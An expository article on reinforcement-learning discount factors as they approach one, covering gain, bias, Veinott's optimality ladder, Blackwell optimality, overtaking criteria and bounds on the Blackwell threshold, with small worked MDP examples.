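# Optimal behaviour as the discount factor approaches one

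## Discount factors, average reward and the patient limit

A discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 99 per cent at γ = 0.999. Economists use discount factors to describe how people and firms weigh the present against the future. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, use discount factors to define what the program should achieve. The patient limit is what values and optimal policies tend to as γ approaches 1.

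Setting γ to exactly 1 treats all times alike and works for tasks that end, but many tasks have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. In such tasks the total reward can grow to infinity. If two ways of acting both have infinite totals, comparing the totals does not rank them, even if one earns twice as much reward per step.

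### Agents, environments and policies

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and everything outside it is the environment. Economists normally use "agent" to mean a person or a firm, but in reinforcement learning the agent is the learning algorithm, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of how an agent interacts with its environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these rewards and probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state or after each history.

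Rawat uses a tiny MDP that is useful for checking definitions. Each period, a maintenance manager keeps or replaces a bus engine, which has either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine then moves to high mileage with probability one half. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and always brings back low mileage. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one.

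### Value, gain, bias and regret

The discounted value of a policy, starting from state s, is the expected weighted sum of its rewards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

For the keep-then-replace policy at γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 5.34 from low mileage and 4.31 from high mileage. These values are hard to compare across discount factors because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which grows with γ regardless of the rewards. Multiplying by 1−γ removes this effect and gives the normalised value, a weighted average of rewards that always lies between the lowest and highest reward. The engine's normalised values at γ = 0.9 are 0.534 and 0.431.

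The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step, with no discounting at all:

g(s) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎]

Under the keep-then-replace policy, the engine spends two thirds of its periods at low mileage and one third at high mileage. The gain is therefore 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5 from either starting point.

In a finite MDP the normalised discounted value of any fixed stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state) tends to its gain as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the result to an expansion that the mathematician David Blackwell published in 1962:

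V(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The term h(s) is the bias, which is the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain before the policy settles down. If we multiply the whole equation by 1−γ, only the gain remains as γ approaches one. The engine example shows both effects.

| γ | Normalised value from low mileage | Normalised value from high mileage | V − g/(1−γ), low | V − g/(1−γ), high |
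|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.534 | 0.431 | 0.345 | −0.690 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 0.334 | −0.669 |
| 0.999 | 0.5003 | 0.4993 | 0.333 | −0.667 |
| limit | 0.5 (gain) | 0.5 (gain) | 1/3 (bias) | −2/3 (bias) |

A manager who starts with a worn engine stays one unit of reward behind a manager who starts with a fresh one. Both have the same gain, because one unit spread over an endless future adds nothing to the average reward per step, but their biases differ by that unit.

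If we weight the two starting states by how often the engine occupies them, two thirds and one third, the normalised values average exactly 0.5 at any γ. This identity has misled people, because maximising discounted value does not always maximise average reward, as Naik and colleagues warn. Common learning algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value from the agent's current state, and that choice depends on γ. In the engine problem, when γ is below about 0.61, the policy that maximises discounted value never replaces a worn engine, and the gain drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

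Value, gain and bias all describe a given policy in a given MDP. An agent that does not yet know the MDP has to learn, and loses reward while it does. Regret is the reward lost compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 on average and another 0.5, and a player tries the worse one 200 times before giving it up. The player's regret is 200 × 0.1 = 20. As with bias, a finite regret leaves the long-run average untouched, and so would a regret of 20,000. (Rawat lists several other uses of the word; this one is cumulative regret.)

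### The effective horizon

When γ is below 1, rewards far enough in the future hardly matter. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the remaining discount weight. The common rule of thumb is 1/(1−γ), which gives 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Those steps hold only a little under two thirds of the weight. Covering all but 1 per cent takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

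Discount factors that are nearly equal can describe very different agents. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the rule-of-thumb horizon, 1/(1 − γ), by half a step, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it by 900 steps.

### Why discount at all?

People discount for several reasons. Dewanto and Gallagher draw the most important distinction, between discounting that is part of the problem and "artificial" discounting, which is added to make the problem easier to solve.

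A real time preference belongs in the statement of the problem. A lender who can earn interest at (1−γ)/γ per period, about 5.3 per cent when γ = 0.95, values a pound next period at γ pounds today. Rawat gives the axiomatic version, which goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1960. If people's preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates, and they prefer a reward sooner to an equal one later, they must discount by a single constant factor.

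The discount factor γ can also represent a chance that the process ends. If the process stops with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total of rewards up to the stopping time equals the discounted value. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions across life history, economics and machine learning, therefore treats 1−γ as a termination hazard, as for an animal that may die before it breeds. The equivalence requires a constant hazard. Dewanto and Gallagher note that one fixed γ may misrepresent the risk if the way a robot drives affects how soon it breaks down.

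Finite sums are a convenience. Nobody who runs a data centre cares less about next year's temperature because the total would otherwise diverge.

The computational reasons for discounting are also conveniences, though substantial ones. Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, starts from a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly recomputes it from the values of the states that may follow. With discounting, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Seven sweeps are therefore enough to halve the error at γ = 0.9, but guaranteeing the same reduction takes 693 sweeps at 0.999, and at γ = 1 this guarantee no longer exists. Learning also takes more samples as γ approaches 1. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies the plain method of estimating the transition probabilities from samples and then solving the estimated MDP. For a fixed permitted error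 in discounted value, the number of samples this method needs in the worst case grows as the cube of 1/(1−γ), so it needs a million times as many at 0.999 as at 0.9. Much of this increase arises because the values themselves are a hundred times larger. For a fixed error in the normalised value, the number of samples grows by a factor of a hundred.

In practice, papers mix the two kinds of reason for discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists time preference, unknown termination times and lower approximation error in a single sentence on what discounting does. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but lowering it makes training deep neural networks noticeably more stable, even when the objective is undiscounted.

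Adding a discount factor that is not part of the original problem can change which behaviour is optimal. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and give an example in which a robot must move along a line from position 0 to position 5. Each step from position x costs x + 1, and costs stop at the goal. Walking straight there costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step for ever. At γ = 0.9, the endless pushing has a discounted cost of 10 and the walk about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at 0. The walk has the lower discounted cost only when γ exceeds about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting may suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but object to it in robotics, where costs are physical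 quantities such as time and energy. They do not consider a γ very close to 1 a reliable fix, and point to average cost per step as another way to keep the sums bounded.

### Moves that the agent can and cannot undo

How much an early choice matters to a patient agent depends on whether the agent can reverse it. An MDP is communicating if the agent can reach every state from every other by choosing a suitable policy. Zurek and Chen state this condition equivalently as having a finite diameter. The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states furthest apart when the agent takes the quickest route. The bus engine has a diameter of 2, because a fresh engine takes two periods on average to wear out and the manager can replace a worn one in a single period. In a communicating MDP the best attainable gain is the same from every state, so an early mistake loses some reward but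 doesn't reduce the long-run average the agent can still attain.

An MDP is multichain if some policy has two or more separate regions of states, each of which the process never leaves after entering. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the example of a robot that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back up. The best attainable gain in such MDPs can differ from state to state, and one bad move may lead into a trap, where that gain is permanently lower.

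An MDP can be multichain even if the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose two rooms are joined by an open door. Under the policy of staying in the current room, each room is a separate region, so the MDP is multichain by the strict definition. It is also communicating, because the agent can walk through the door at any time. An MDP is weakly communicating if it consists of one set of mutually reachable states that the agent cannot leave, plus perhaps some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The best attainable gain is then the same from every state. Only an MDP that is not even weakly communicating can contain a choice that permanently lowers the long-run average reward the agent can attain.

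### Ten now or one for ever

In the smallest problem of this irreversible kind, an agent chooses once between a reward of 10 now, with nothing afterwards, and a reward of 1 per step for ever, starting now. The single reward has a discounted value of 10 at every γ. The stream's is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the stream is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.9.

In normalised terms the stream is always worth 1. The lump is worth 10(1−γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.8, 0.01 at γ = 0.999, and approaches the lump's gain of 0 as γ approaches one. An agent with γ = 0.8 that takes the lump makes no error by its own standard, which differs from that of the agent with γ = 0.95. No single discount factor is patient enough for all problems of this form, because the ranking reverses at γ = 1 − 1/L for a lump of L, which is 0.999 for a lump of 1,000. For any given lump, though, raising γ beyond that point does not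 change the ranking again.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, that in tasks without a finite length, the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution until someone chooses a discounting scheme. Sometimes an interest rate or a known risk of ending determines the discount. Otherwise it is a modelling choice, and letting γ go to 1 is the obvious way to reduce its influence.

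But the order of operations matters. Naik and colleagues point out that one can take the limit of each policy's normalised value and then choose the best policy, or find the best policy for each γ and then follow those policies as γ approaches one. The first approach maximises the gain and ignores whatever happens in any finite stretch of time. The second, in a finite MDP, leads to Blackwell optimality, meaning optimality for every discount factor above some value below 1. The two do not always select the same behaviour, and outside finite MDPs, or for an agent that has yet to learn what its environment is, it is not obvious that either is a good guide. If the discount is only a modelling choice, it is therefore unclear which notion of optimal behaviour to use as it approaches one.

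## Four routes that differ in early and late rewards

A small example with no randomness and a single decision shows where the candidate criteria give different results. From a start state, an agent picks one of four routes and stays on it forever. The table gives each route's rewards and its discounted value at four discount factors.

| Route | Rewards | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
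| A | 5, then 1 for ever | 6 | 9 | 14 | 104 |
| B | 0, then 2 for ever | 2 | 8 | 18 | 198 |
| C | 3, 0, then 2 for ever | 4 | 9.4 | 19.2 | 199.02 |
| D | 0, 3, then 2 for ever | 2.5 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 198.99 |

An impatient agent takes A for its large first reward, and a patient one takes C. The values of these two routes are

V(A) = 5 + γ/(1−γ) and V(C) = 3 + 2γ²/(1−γ)

A and C are worth the same when 2γ² + γ − 2 = 0, which gives γ = (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.781. C is worth 3 − 2γ more than B and 3(1−γ) more than D, and both differences are positive at every γ below 1. A is therefore the best route when γ is below 0.781, and C is best at every γ above that, which makes C Blackwell-optimal. If 1−γ is the chance that the process ends after each step, A is best when that chance exceeds about 22 per cent.

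### What gain and bias can separate

An agent that maximises average reward compares only the gains, which are 1 for A and 2 for the other routes. It rejects A, and would still reject A if the first reward were five million. It has no preference among B, C and D.

Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the gain "underselective" for this reason. In their simplest example, two actions have the same gain because both lead to the same endless stream of 1s, but one earns a reward of 100 on the way and the other earns 1. *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* points out that average reward also fails to distinguish between paths for a robot that has to reach a goal and stop there, even if one path loses much more reward than the other.

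The bias resolves some of these ties. B falls 2 short of its gain in the first step and matches it afterwards, so its bias is −2. C starts 1 above its gain and then falls 2 below it, for a bias of −1. D starts 2 below and then rises 1 above, which also makes −1. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the average-optimal policies, so B drops out while C and D tie. (A has a bias of 4, but its lower gain has already ruled it out.)

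C and D give the same rewards in a different order. C gives its reward of 3 one step sooner, which is worth 3 − 3γ to a discounting agent. This advantage approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, but it is positive for every γ below 1.

### The expansion behind the comparison

The expansion of discounted value into gain, bias and a vanishing remainder also accounts for the timing of rewards, which first shows up in the remainder. Take any route that pays rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and eventually settles at a constant reward g. Splitting every reward into g and a deviation from g gives

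V = g/(1−γ) + (r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …

Only finitely many deviations differ from zero. As γ approaches 1, their weights all approach 1 and their sum approaches the bias. For the next term, we can write γ as 1 − (1−γ), so that γᵗ is approximately 1 − t(1−γ). Each deviation then contributes −t(1−γ) times its size on top of its share of the bias. For the four routes, the result is exact:

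V(A) = 1/(1−γ) + 4

V(B) = 2/(1−γ) − 2

V(C) = 2/(1−γ) − 1 + 2(1−γ)

V(D) = 2/(1−γ) − 1 − (1−γ)

Subtracting the last line from the one above it leaves 3(1−γ), the advantage of being paid early.

In a finite MDP with random transitions, a stationary policy's rewards may never settle exactly, and the series usually has infinitely many terms. Katehakis and Rothblum (1996), in *Finite State Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, credit Miller and Veinott with deriving the full expansion in 1969 and proving that each coefficient can be computed in finitely many arithmetic operations. Their version uses powers of the interest rate (1−γ)/γ instead of 1−γ, which changes some of the coefficients but never the ranking of the policies.

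*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines each later coefficient as the bias computed after replacing the reward in every state with minus that state's previous bias. Along route C, the ordinary bias is −1 at the start, −2 after the first payment and 0 from then on. These sum to −3, so the next-order bias at the start is 3. Along D, the ordinary biases are −1, then 1, then 0, so the next-order bias is 0 and C again leads by 3.

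### Veinott's ladder

In 1969 Veinott turned the expansion into a family of criteria. Dewanto and Gallagher give the definition. A policy with value V* is n-discount optimal if, for every starting state and every rival stationary policy with value V,

the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (V* − V)/(1−γ)ⁿ is at least 0

The number n can be −1, 0, 1 and so on. At n = −1 the formula multiplies the difference by 1−γ, so only a difference in gain survives. At n = 0 it leaves the difference alone, and a difference in bias survives as well. At n = 1 it divides by 1−γ, which magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish. C's lead over its rivals then looks like this:

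| C's lead over | n = −1 (gain) | n = 0 (bias) | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| B | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each stricter optimality criterion rules out one more route. Policies are ranked the way words are alphabetized, first by gain, then by bias if the gains are equal, and then by the next coefficient if the biases are equal too. A policy that is optimal under one criterion is also optimal under every weaker one.

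Suppose one route gives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and another gives 0, 2, 0 before both join the same endless stream of rewards. The first route's value exceeds the second's by 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1−γ)², so the two routes have equal gain, equal bias and equal coefficients at n = 1. They first differ at n = 2, where the first route is better.

A policy that is optimal at every level is Blackwell-optimal. Veinott showed that in a finite MDP it is enough to check levels up to n = the number of states. Later work lowers this bound by subtracting the number of separate regions in which the process can settle under the Blackwell-optimal policy. The four routes need five states (the start, one in-between state each for C and D, and two states that pay 1 or 2 for ever) and have two such regions, so the refined bound is n = 3, although n = 1 is enough here. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and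 Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) lowers the general bound considerably. For whole-number rewards and rational transition probabilities, its bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of states, multiplied by a factor that rises slowly with the size of the rewards.

Higher levels take more computation. One linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can find an average-optimal policy. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* splits the search for a bias-optimal policy into three simple MDPs. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe a method for reaching Blackwell optimality that takes three linear programs per level, or 3(S + 1) in total for S states. They knew of no public implementation.

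### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

C is the best route at every γ above 0.781. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted ones and proved that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1, because two policies cannot keep alternating as the better one as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof in the following steps.

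1. Fix a stationary policy. Its value in each state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state. Solving the equations by Cramer's rule expresses each value as a ratio of two determinants, and each determinant is a polynomial in γ.
2. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is then also a ratio of polynomials. Such a ratio either equals zero everywhere or has finitely many zeros, so two policies that are not always equal can cross only finitely often. For C and A, the difference is (2γ² + γ − 2)/(1−γ), which has one zero between 0 and 1.
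3. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies and finitely many states. Among all the crossings there is therefore a last one, at some discount factor below 1.
4. Choose any γ beyond the last crossing, and a stationary policy that is optimal from every state at that γ. (One always exists in a discounted finite MDP.) A rival would have to cross this policy to do better at a higher γ, and no crossings remain. The policy is therefore optimal from there all the way to 1.

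In the example, A's value crosses C's at a discount factor of 0.781, D's at 0.807 and B's at 5/6, about 0.833. C is the best route from 0.781 onwards, so the later two crossings only change the order of the other routes. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a related result, published by Smallwood in 1966, that the whole range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each. Here there are two intervals, with A optimal below 0.781 and C optimal above it.

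The Brown University course notes *Blackwell Optimality* reach the same conclusion by contradiction. There are finitely many stationary policies, so one of them must be optimal for an infinite sequence of discount factors approaching 1. If that policy were not Blackwell-optimal, another policy would do better than it along a second such sequence. The values of the two policies would then cross infinitely often, which is impossible because both are ratios of polynomials in the discount factor.

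It is possible to know that the crossings stop without knowing which policy is best after the last one. Katehakis and Rothblum therefore call Blackwell's argument non-constructive. They credit Veinott with a constructive proof, since comparing finitely many coefficients identifies the best policy.

The proof depends on having finitely many policies to compare and on their values being ratios of polynomials in γ. In *robust* MDPs, where the agent plans against the worst case in a set of possible transition probabilities, the values are not always ratios of polynomials. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example of two value functions that cross infinitely often near γ = 1.

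### When the agent cares about risk

Both parts of the argument also fail for an agent that dislikes risk. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, replace the expected discounted total by

(1/λ) · ln E[exp(λ × discounted total)]

where λ measures the attitude to risk. With λ below 0, a gamble is worth less than its average payoff. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary expectation. On the four routes every total is certain, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the ranking stays the same.

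With randomness, however, an optimal discounted policy may have to vary with time. After n steps, discounting has multiplied the remaining rewards by γⁿ, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by γⁿ. The agent therefore becomes less sensitive to risk over time, and the best action in a given state can change from one step to the next. There are infinitely many time-varying policies, and their values are no longer ratios of polynomials.

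A weaker result still holds, and *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) proves it by a different method. For any fixed step n, the stationary policy that always uses the optimal discounted policy's step-n rule has the best risk-sensitive average reward for all γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be can depend on n. Pitera and Stettner state the result for MDPs in which every action has some chance of leading from any state to any other in one step, and note that weaker mixing conditions are enough. Like Blackwell's theorem, theirs links discounted and average optimality, but it does not provide one policy that is optimal for every γ near 1.

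### Overtaking and endless streams of welfare

One can also try to compare endless reward streams without discounting. A policy is overtaking-optimal if, against every rival, its lead in total expected reward has a lower limit of at least zero as the number of steps grows. C's total draws level with A's at the fifth step and leads from the sixth. C stays permanently 1 ahead of B. Its lead over D is 3 after the first step and 0 from the second step on, so C and D are both overtaking-optimal.

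Sometimes no policy is overtaking-optimal. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives a deterministic example adapted from Denardo and Miller. One choice yields 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first stream's lead in total reward alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c lies between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither choice is overtaking-optimal. Veinott proposed averaging the lead over time. In this example the average tends to 1 − c, so the first stream is better when c is below 1. This *average-overtaking* criterion selects the same policies as bias optimality in finite MDPs, but Flynn, in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, shows that the equivalence can fail with infinitely many states.

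Economists face the same problem when the numbers in a stream represent the welfare of successive generations. Discounting then gives later people less weight, which Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928. In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) use discounting only to add up the streams. Their criterion, limit-discounted utilitarianism, ranks stream u at least as high as stream v if the discounted sum of the differences uₜ − vₜ has a lower limit of at least zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

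Suppose we postpone the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … by one generation and give the new first generation c. The discounted difference between the original and the postponed stream is 1/(1+γ) − c, which tends to 1/2 − c. The streams are equally good if c = 1/2, the original's average welfare. Overtaking cannot rank them for any c between 0 and 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize this to a *compensation principle*, under which a society can postpone a stream by one generation without loss if the new first generation receives the stream's average. They add two conditions, that making some generation better off and none worse off must be an improvement, and that adding the same stream to both streams being compared must not change their ranking. On all pairs of streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats, limit-discounted utilitarianism is the only ranking that satisfies all three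 conditions.

Whenever overtaking ranks one stream at least as high as another, limit-discounted utilitarianism does too, but it sometimes ranks two streams equally when overtaking ranks one strictly higher. For example, it ranks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … equally because both add up to 1. A standard version of overtaking ranks the first stream, which has no delay, strictly higher.

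The criterion cannot rank every pair of streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream from blocks whose lengths grow like factorials, so its discounted sum keeps swinging between 3/4 and 1 as the discount factor approaches one. The criterion therefore cannot rank that stream against a single payment of 0.9. Stationary policies in finite MDPs never produce such streams, because their expected rewards approach a repeating pattern exponentially fast.

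Limit-discounted utilitarianism compares policies in the same way as the bias level (n = 0) of Veinott's ladder. It takes the limit of the difference in their values as the discount factor approaches one. For C and D that limit is zero, so it ranks them equally. A Blackwell-optimal agent prefers C, because C has the higher value at all discount factors below one that are close enough to it.

### The case for each criterion

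Average reward is attractive mainly because it doesn't require choosing a discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher favour it for this reason when discounting is not part of the task. If a system runs long enough, the rewards that average reward ignores are also a tiny share of the total. Over a million steps, for example, B collects 1,999,998 and C collects 1,999,999.

A route that gives no reward for a million steps and then 2 per step forever has the same gain as route C. Boone and Tuynman call the gain criterion "often too asymptotic" and use a stricter one to count immediate losses.

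Jonsson's axioms support going at least as far as the bias. He considers rankings that satisfy five conditions:

- A stream that is better at some time and never worse is better overall.
- Swapping two rewards within a stream makes no difference.
- If one stream is strictly better than another when both are cut off at any late enough date, it is at least as good in full.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their order.
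- Adding the same stream to both does not change their order either.

Ranking policies by average reward violates the first condition. Jonsson proves that, for any ranking that meets all five conditions, a policy that is optimal among stationary policies is also bias-optimal among them. An agent with such a ranking therefore cannot choose A or B.

The same axioms count against a strict preference for C over D. The two routes differ only by a swap of their first two rewards, so an agent that treats all times alike must be indifferent between them. Blackwell optimality ranks C higher because it compares the routes at discount factors just below one, where earlier rewards still count slightly more. Whether that is a flaw depends on why rewards were discounted. If discounting was only a way to add up an endless stream of rewards, or if the rewards belong to different generations, C and D should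 rank equally. If the discount factor represents a small chance of the process ending, D is worse because the process might end before the 3 arrives.

The disagreement matters little in practice, because an agent that considers C and D equal loses nothing by taking C, and C is the better choice if the true discount factor is anything between 0.781 and 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality on similar grounds, for problems with "no natural, or known, discount factor". A Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, so choosing one does not reduce long-run reward.

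A more practical weakness is that every level of the ladder above the lowest depends on exact ties. If B gave a reward of 2.001 for ever instead of 2, it would have the highest gain and be the only Blackwell-optimal route, yet C would still have a higher value than B at every γ up to about 0.999. An agent that estimates rewards from noisy data can never confirm that two gains are exactly equal.

Boone and Tuynman study how much an agent can learn despite this, in MDPs where it can reach every state from every other. For each level of optimality, up to and including Blackwell optimality, they construct a learning algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. Each algorithm treats nearly tied policies as tied, and narrows the tolerance as data accumulate. But the agent usually cannot tell when it has found a right policy. It can stop after a finite time and certify its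 choice to a given level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for average reward. This condition is the same at every level, so an agent that can certify an average-optimal policy in this way can also certify a Blackwell-optimal one.

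## How close to one the discount factor must be

Suppose an agent earns 2 per step and can pay 1, once, to earn 2 + ε per step from the next step on. Paying changes its discounted value by

−1 + εγ/(1−γ)

which is positive exactly when γ exceeds 1/(1+ε). For ε = 0.01 the agent should pay if γ is above about 0.990, and for ε = 0.001 if γ is above about 0.999. As ε shrinks, the γ needed approaches 1. An equivalent rule is to pay whenever ε is larger than the interest rate (1−γ)/γ.

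At ε = 0 the payment brings no improvement, so refusing it is best at every discount factor. The critical γ therefore rises towards 1 as ε falls towards 0, but equals 0 at ε = 0. As in the choice between a lump sum and an endless stream, no single γ is high enough for every version of the problem. An agent with γ = 0.999 turns down every improvement smaller than 0.001 per step, although each would return more than the payment in the long run.

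### The Blackwell threshold

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell threshold of an MDP, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, as the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. If we know the threshold, or an upper bound on it that is below 1, then solving the discounted problem by a standard method with any larger γ < 1 gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. This policy is also average-optimal, so the same computation solves the average-reward problem, regardless of which states can reach which others.

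Earlier work instead defined the critical discount factor for a given Blackwell-optimal policy, as the smallest value from which that policy stays optimal all the way to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik use a choice between three options to show why this number does not give an algorithm.

| Option | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 0 for ever | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 6, −8, then 0 for ever | 6γ − 8γ² |
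| 3 | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 for ever | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 |

Option 2 is best when γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Option 1 is best below 1/4 and again from 1/2 upwards, so its critical value under the older definition is 1/2. But at γ = 3/4, options 1 and 3 are both worth exactly 1. A solver that uses γ = 3/4 may therefore return option 3, which is worth less than option 1 at every other discount factor, so the Blackwell threshold is 3/4.

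Raising γ until the optimal policy stops changing can also miss the threshold. For any choice of an even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct an MDP with two policies whose ranking reverses at exactly those points. A policy that is optimal for every γ from 0.5 to 0.9999 may therefore be suboptimal at 0.99999.

### Bounds from the size of the problem

We can bound the threshold using the problem's description. As in the existence proof, the values of two policies can cross only where some polynomial in γ is zero. If the rewards and probabilities are fractions, multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial with integer coefficients. Results in number theory called root separation bounds show that the distinct roots of such a polynomial can be very close together only if its degree or coefficients are large. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's proof,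 the polynomial has one root at the crossing point and another at 1, so the crossing point must be at least the minimum root distance away from 1.

Their bound was the first to hold for every finite MDP with rational data, but it is very loose. Consider the payment problem with ε = 0.01, which has two states. Counting rewards in hundredths and subtracting 150 from each makes them 50, −50 and 51 without changing the ranking of policies. The true threshold is about 0.01 below 1, but their formula guarantees a correct answer only once γ is within about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

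Allamigeon and colleagues obtain much better bounds with two changes. First, they compare only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because changing the action in one state can improve any policy that is not optimal at a given discount factor. The polynomials then have degree at most n − 1 for n states, compared with about 2n in earlier work. Second, they write the polynomials in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ. Since ρ is 0 when γ is 1, they then only need to show that the positive roots are not too close to 0. By a bound that Cauchy published in 1837, every positive root is at least 1/(2H) if no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value.

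In the payment problem, with amounts measured in hundredths, paying costs 100 and brings in 1 at every later step. The comparison polynomial 1 − 100ρ has root 0.01, and Cauchy's bound gives 1/200.

For the general result, let all rewards be whole numbers between −W and W, and all transition probabilities multiples of 1/M. At the Blackwell threshold,

1/ρ ≤ 4 · W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

The last factor is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding down, and it roughly doubles with each extra state. Since 1/ρ is one less than the rule-of-thumb horizon 1/(1−γ), the formula bounds how long a horizon the agent needs. For the payment problem, the formula gives a bound of 612 on 1/ρ, whose true value is 100, so any γ above 0.9984 is certain to work. The same bound holds for games in which one of two opponents controls each state.

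#### Random transitions

The factor M^(n−1) makes the required horizon grow exponentially with the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues give an example in which this growth actually occurs. An agent at the bottom of a staircase can stay there with zero reward, or incur a penalty of 2W − 1 to attempt the climb. Each step of the climb succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the bottom. After n − 1 successes in a row, the agent reaches the top, where it receives a reward of 1 per step for ever.

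An agent that keeps trying gets there eventually, so its gain is 1, against 0 for one that stays at the bottom. But only about one attempt in M^(n−1) succeeds, so trying is worthwhile only if 1/ρ is at least (2W − 1) · M^(n−1). With 21 states, fair coin flips and a cost of 1, this threshold is about a million steps. An agent with γ = 0.99999 has a horizon of only 100,000 steps, so it never leaves the bottom.

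In the payment problem, when the threshold was high, an agent that was slightly too impatient lost only ε per step, but here it loses everything it could have earned. The upper bound and the example have the same power of M but differ by roughly a factor of C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋). Whether any MDP attains that factor is an open problem.

#### Deterministic transitions

If every action has only one possible outcome, M is 1 and the exponential factor M^(n−1) disappears, but the threshold can still be high. Suppose an agent can do nothing for a reward of 0, or go round a loop whose rewards are the coefficients of a chosen polynomial. The loop is worth entering exactly when the polynomial is positive at γ. For example, a two-step loop with rewards −10 and then 11 is worth entering only when −10 + 11γ > 0, or γ > 10/11. Finding a deterministic MDP with a high threshold therefore amounts to finding a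 polynomial with small whole-number coefficients and a root just below 1.

With W fixed, the logarithm of the worst-case horizon grows at most in proportion to √n · log n, and the hard examples show that it grows at least as fast as the cube root of n log n. The horizon therefore grows faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential.

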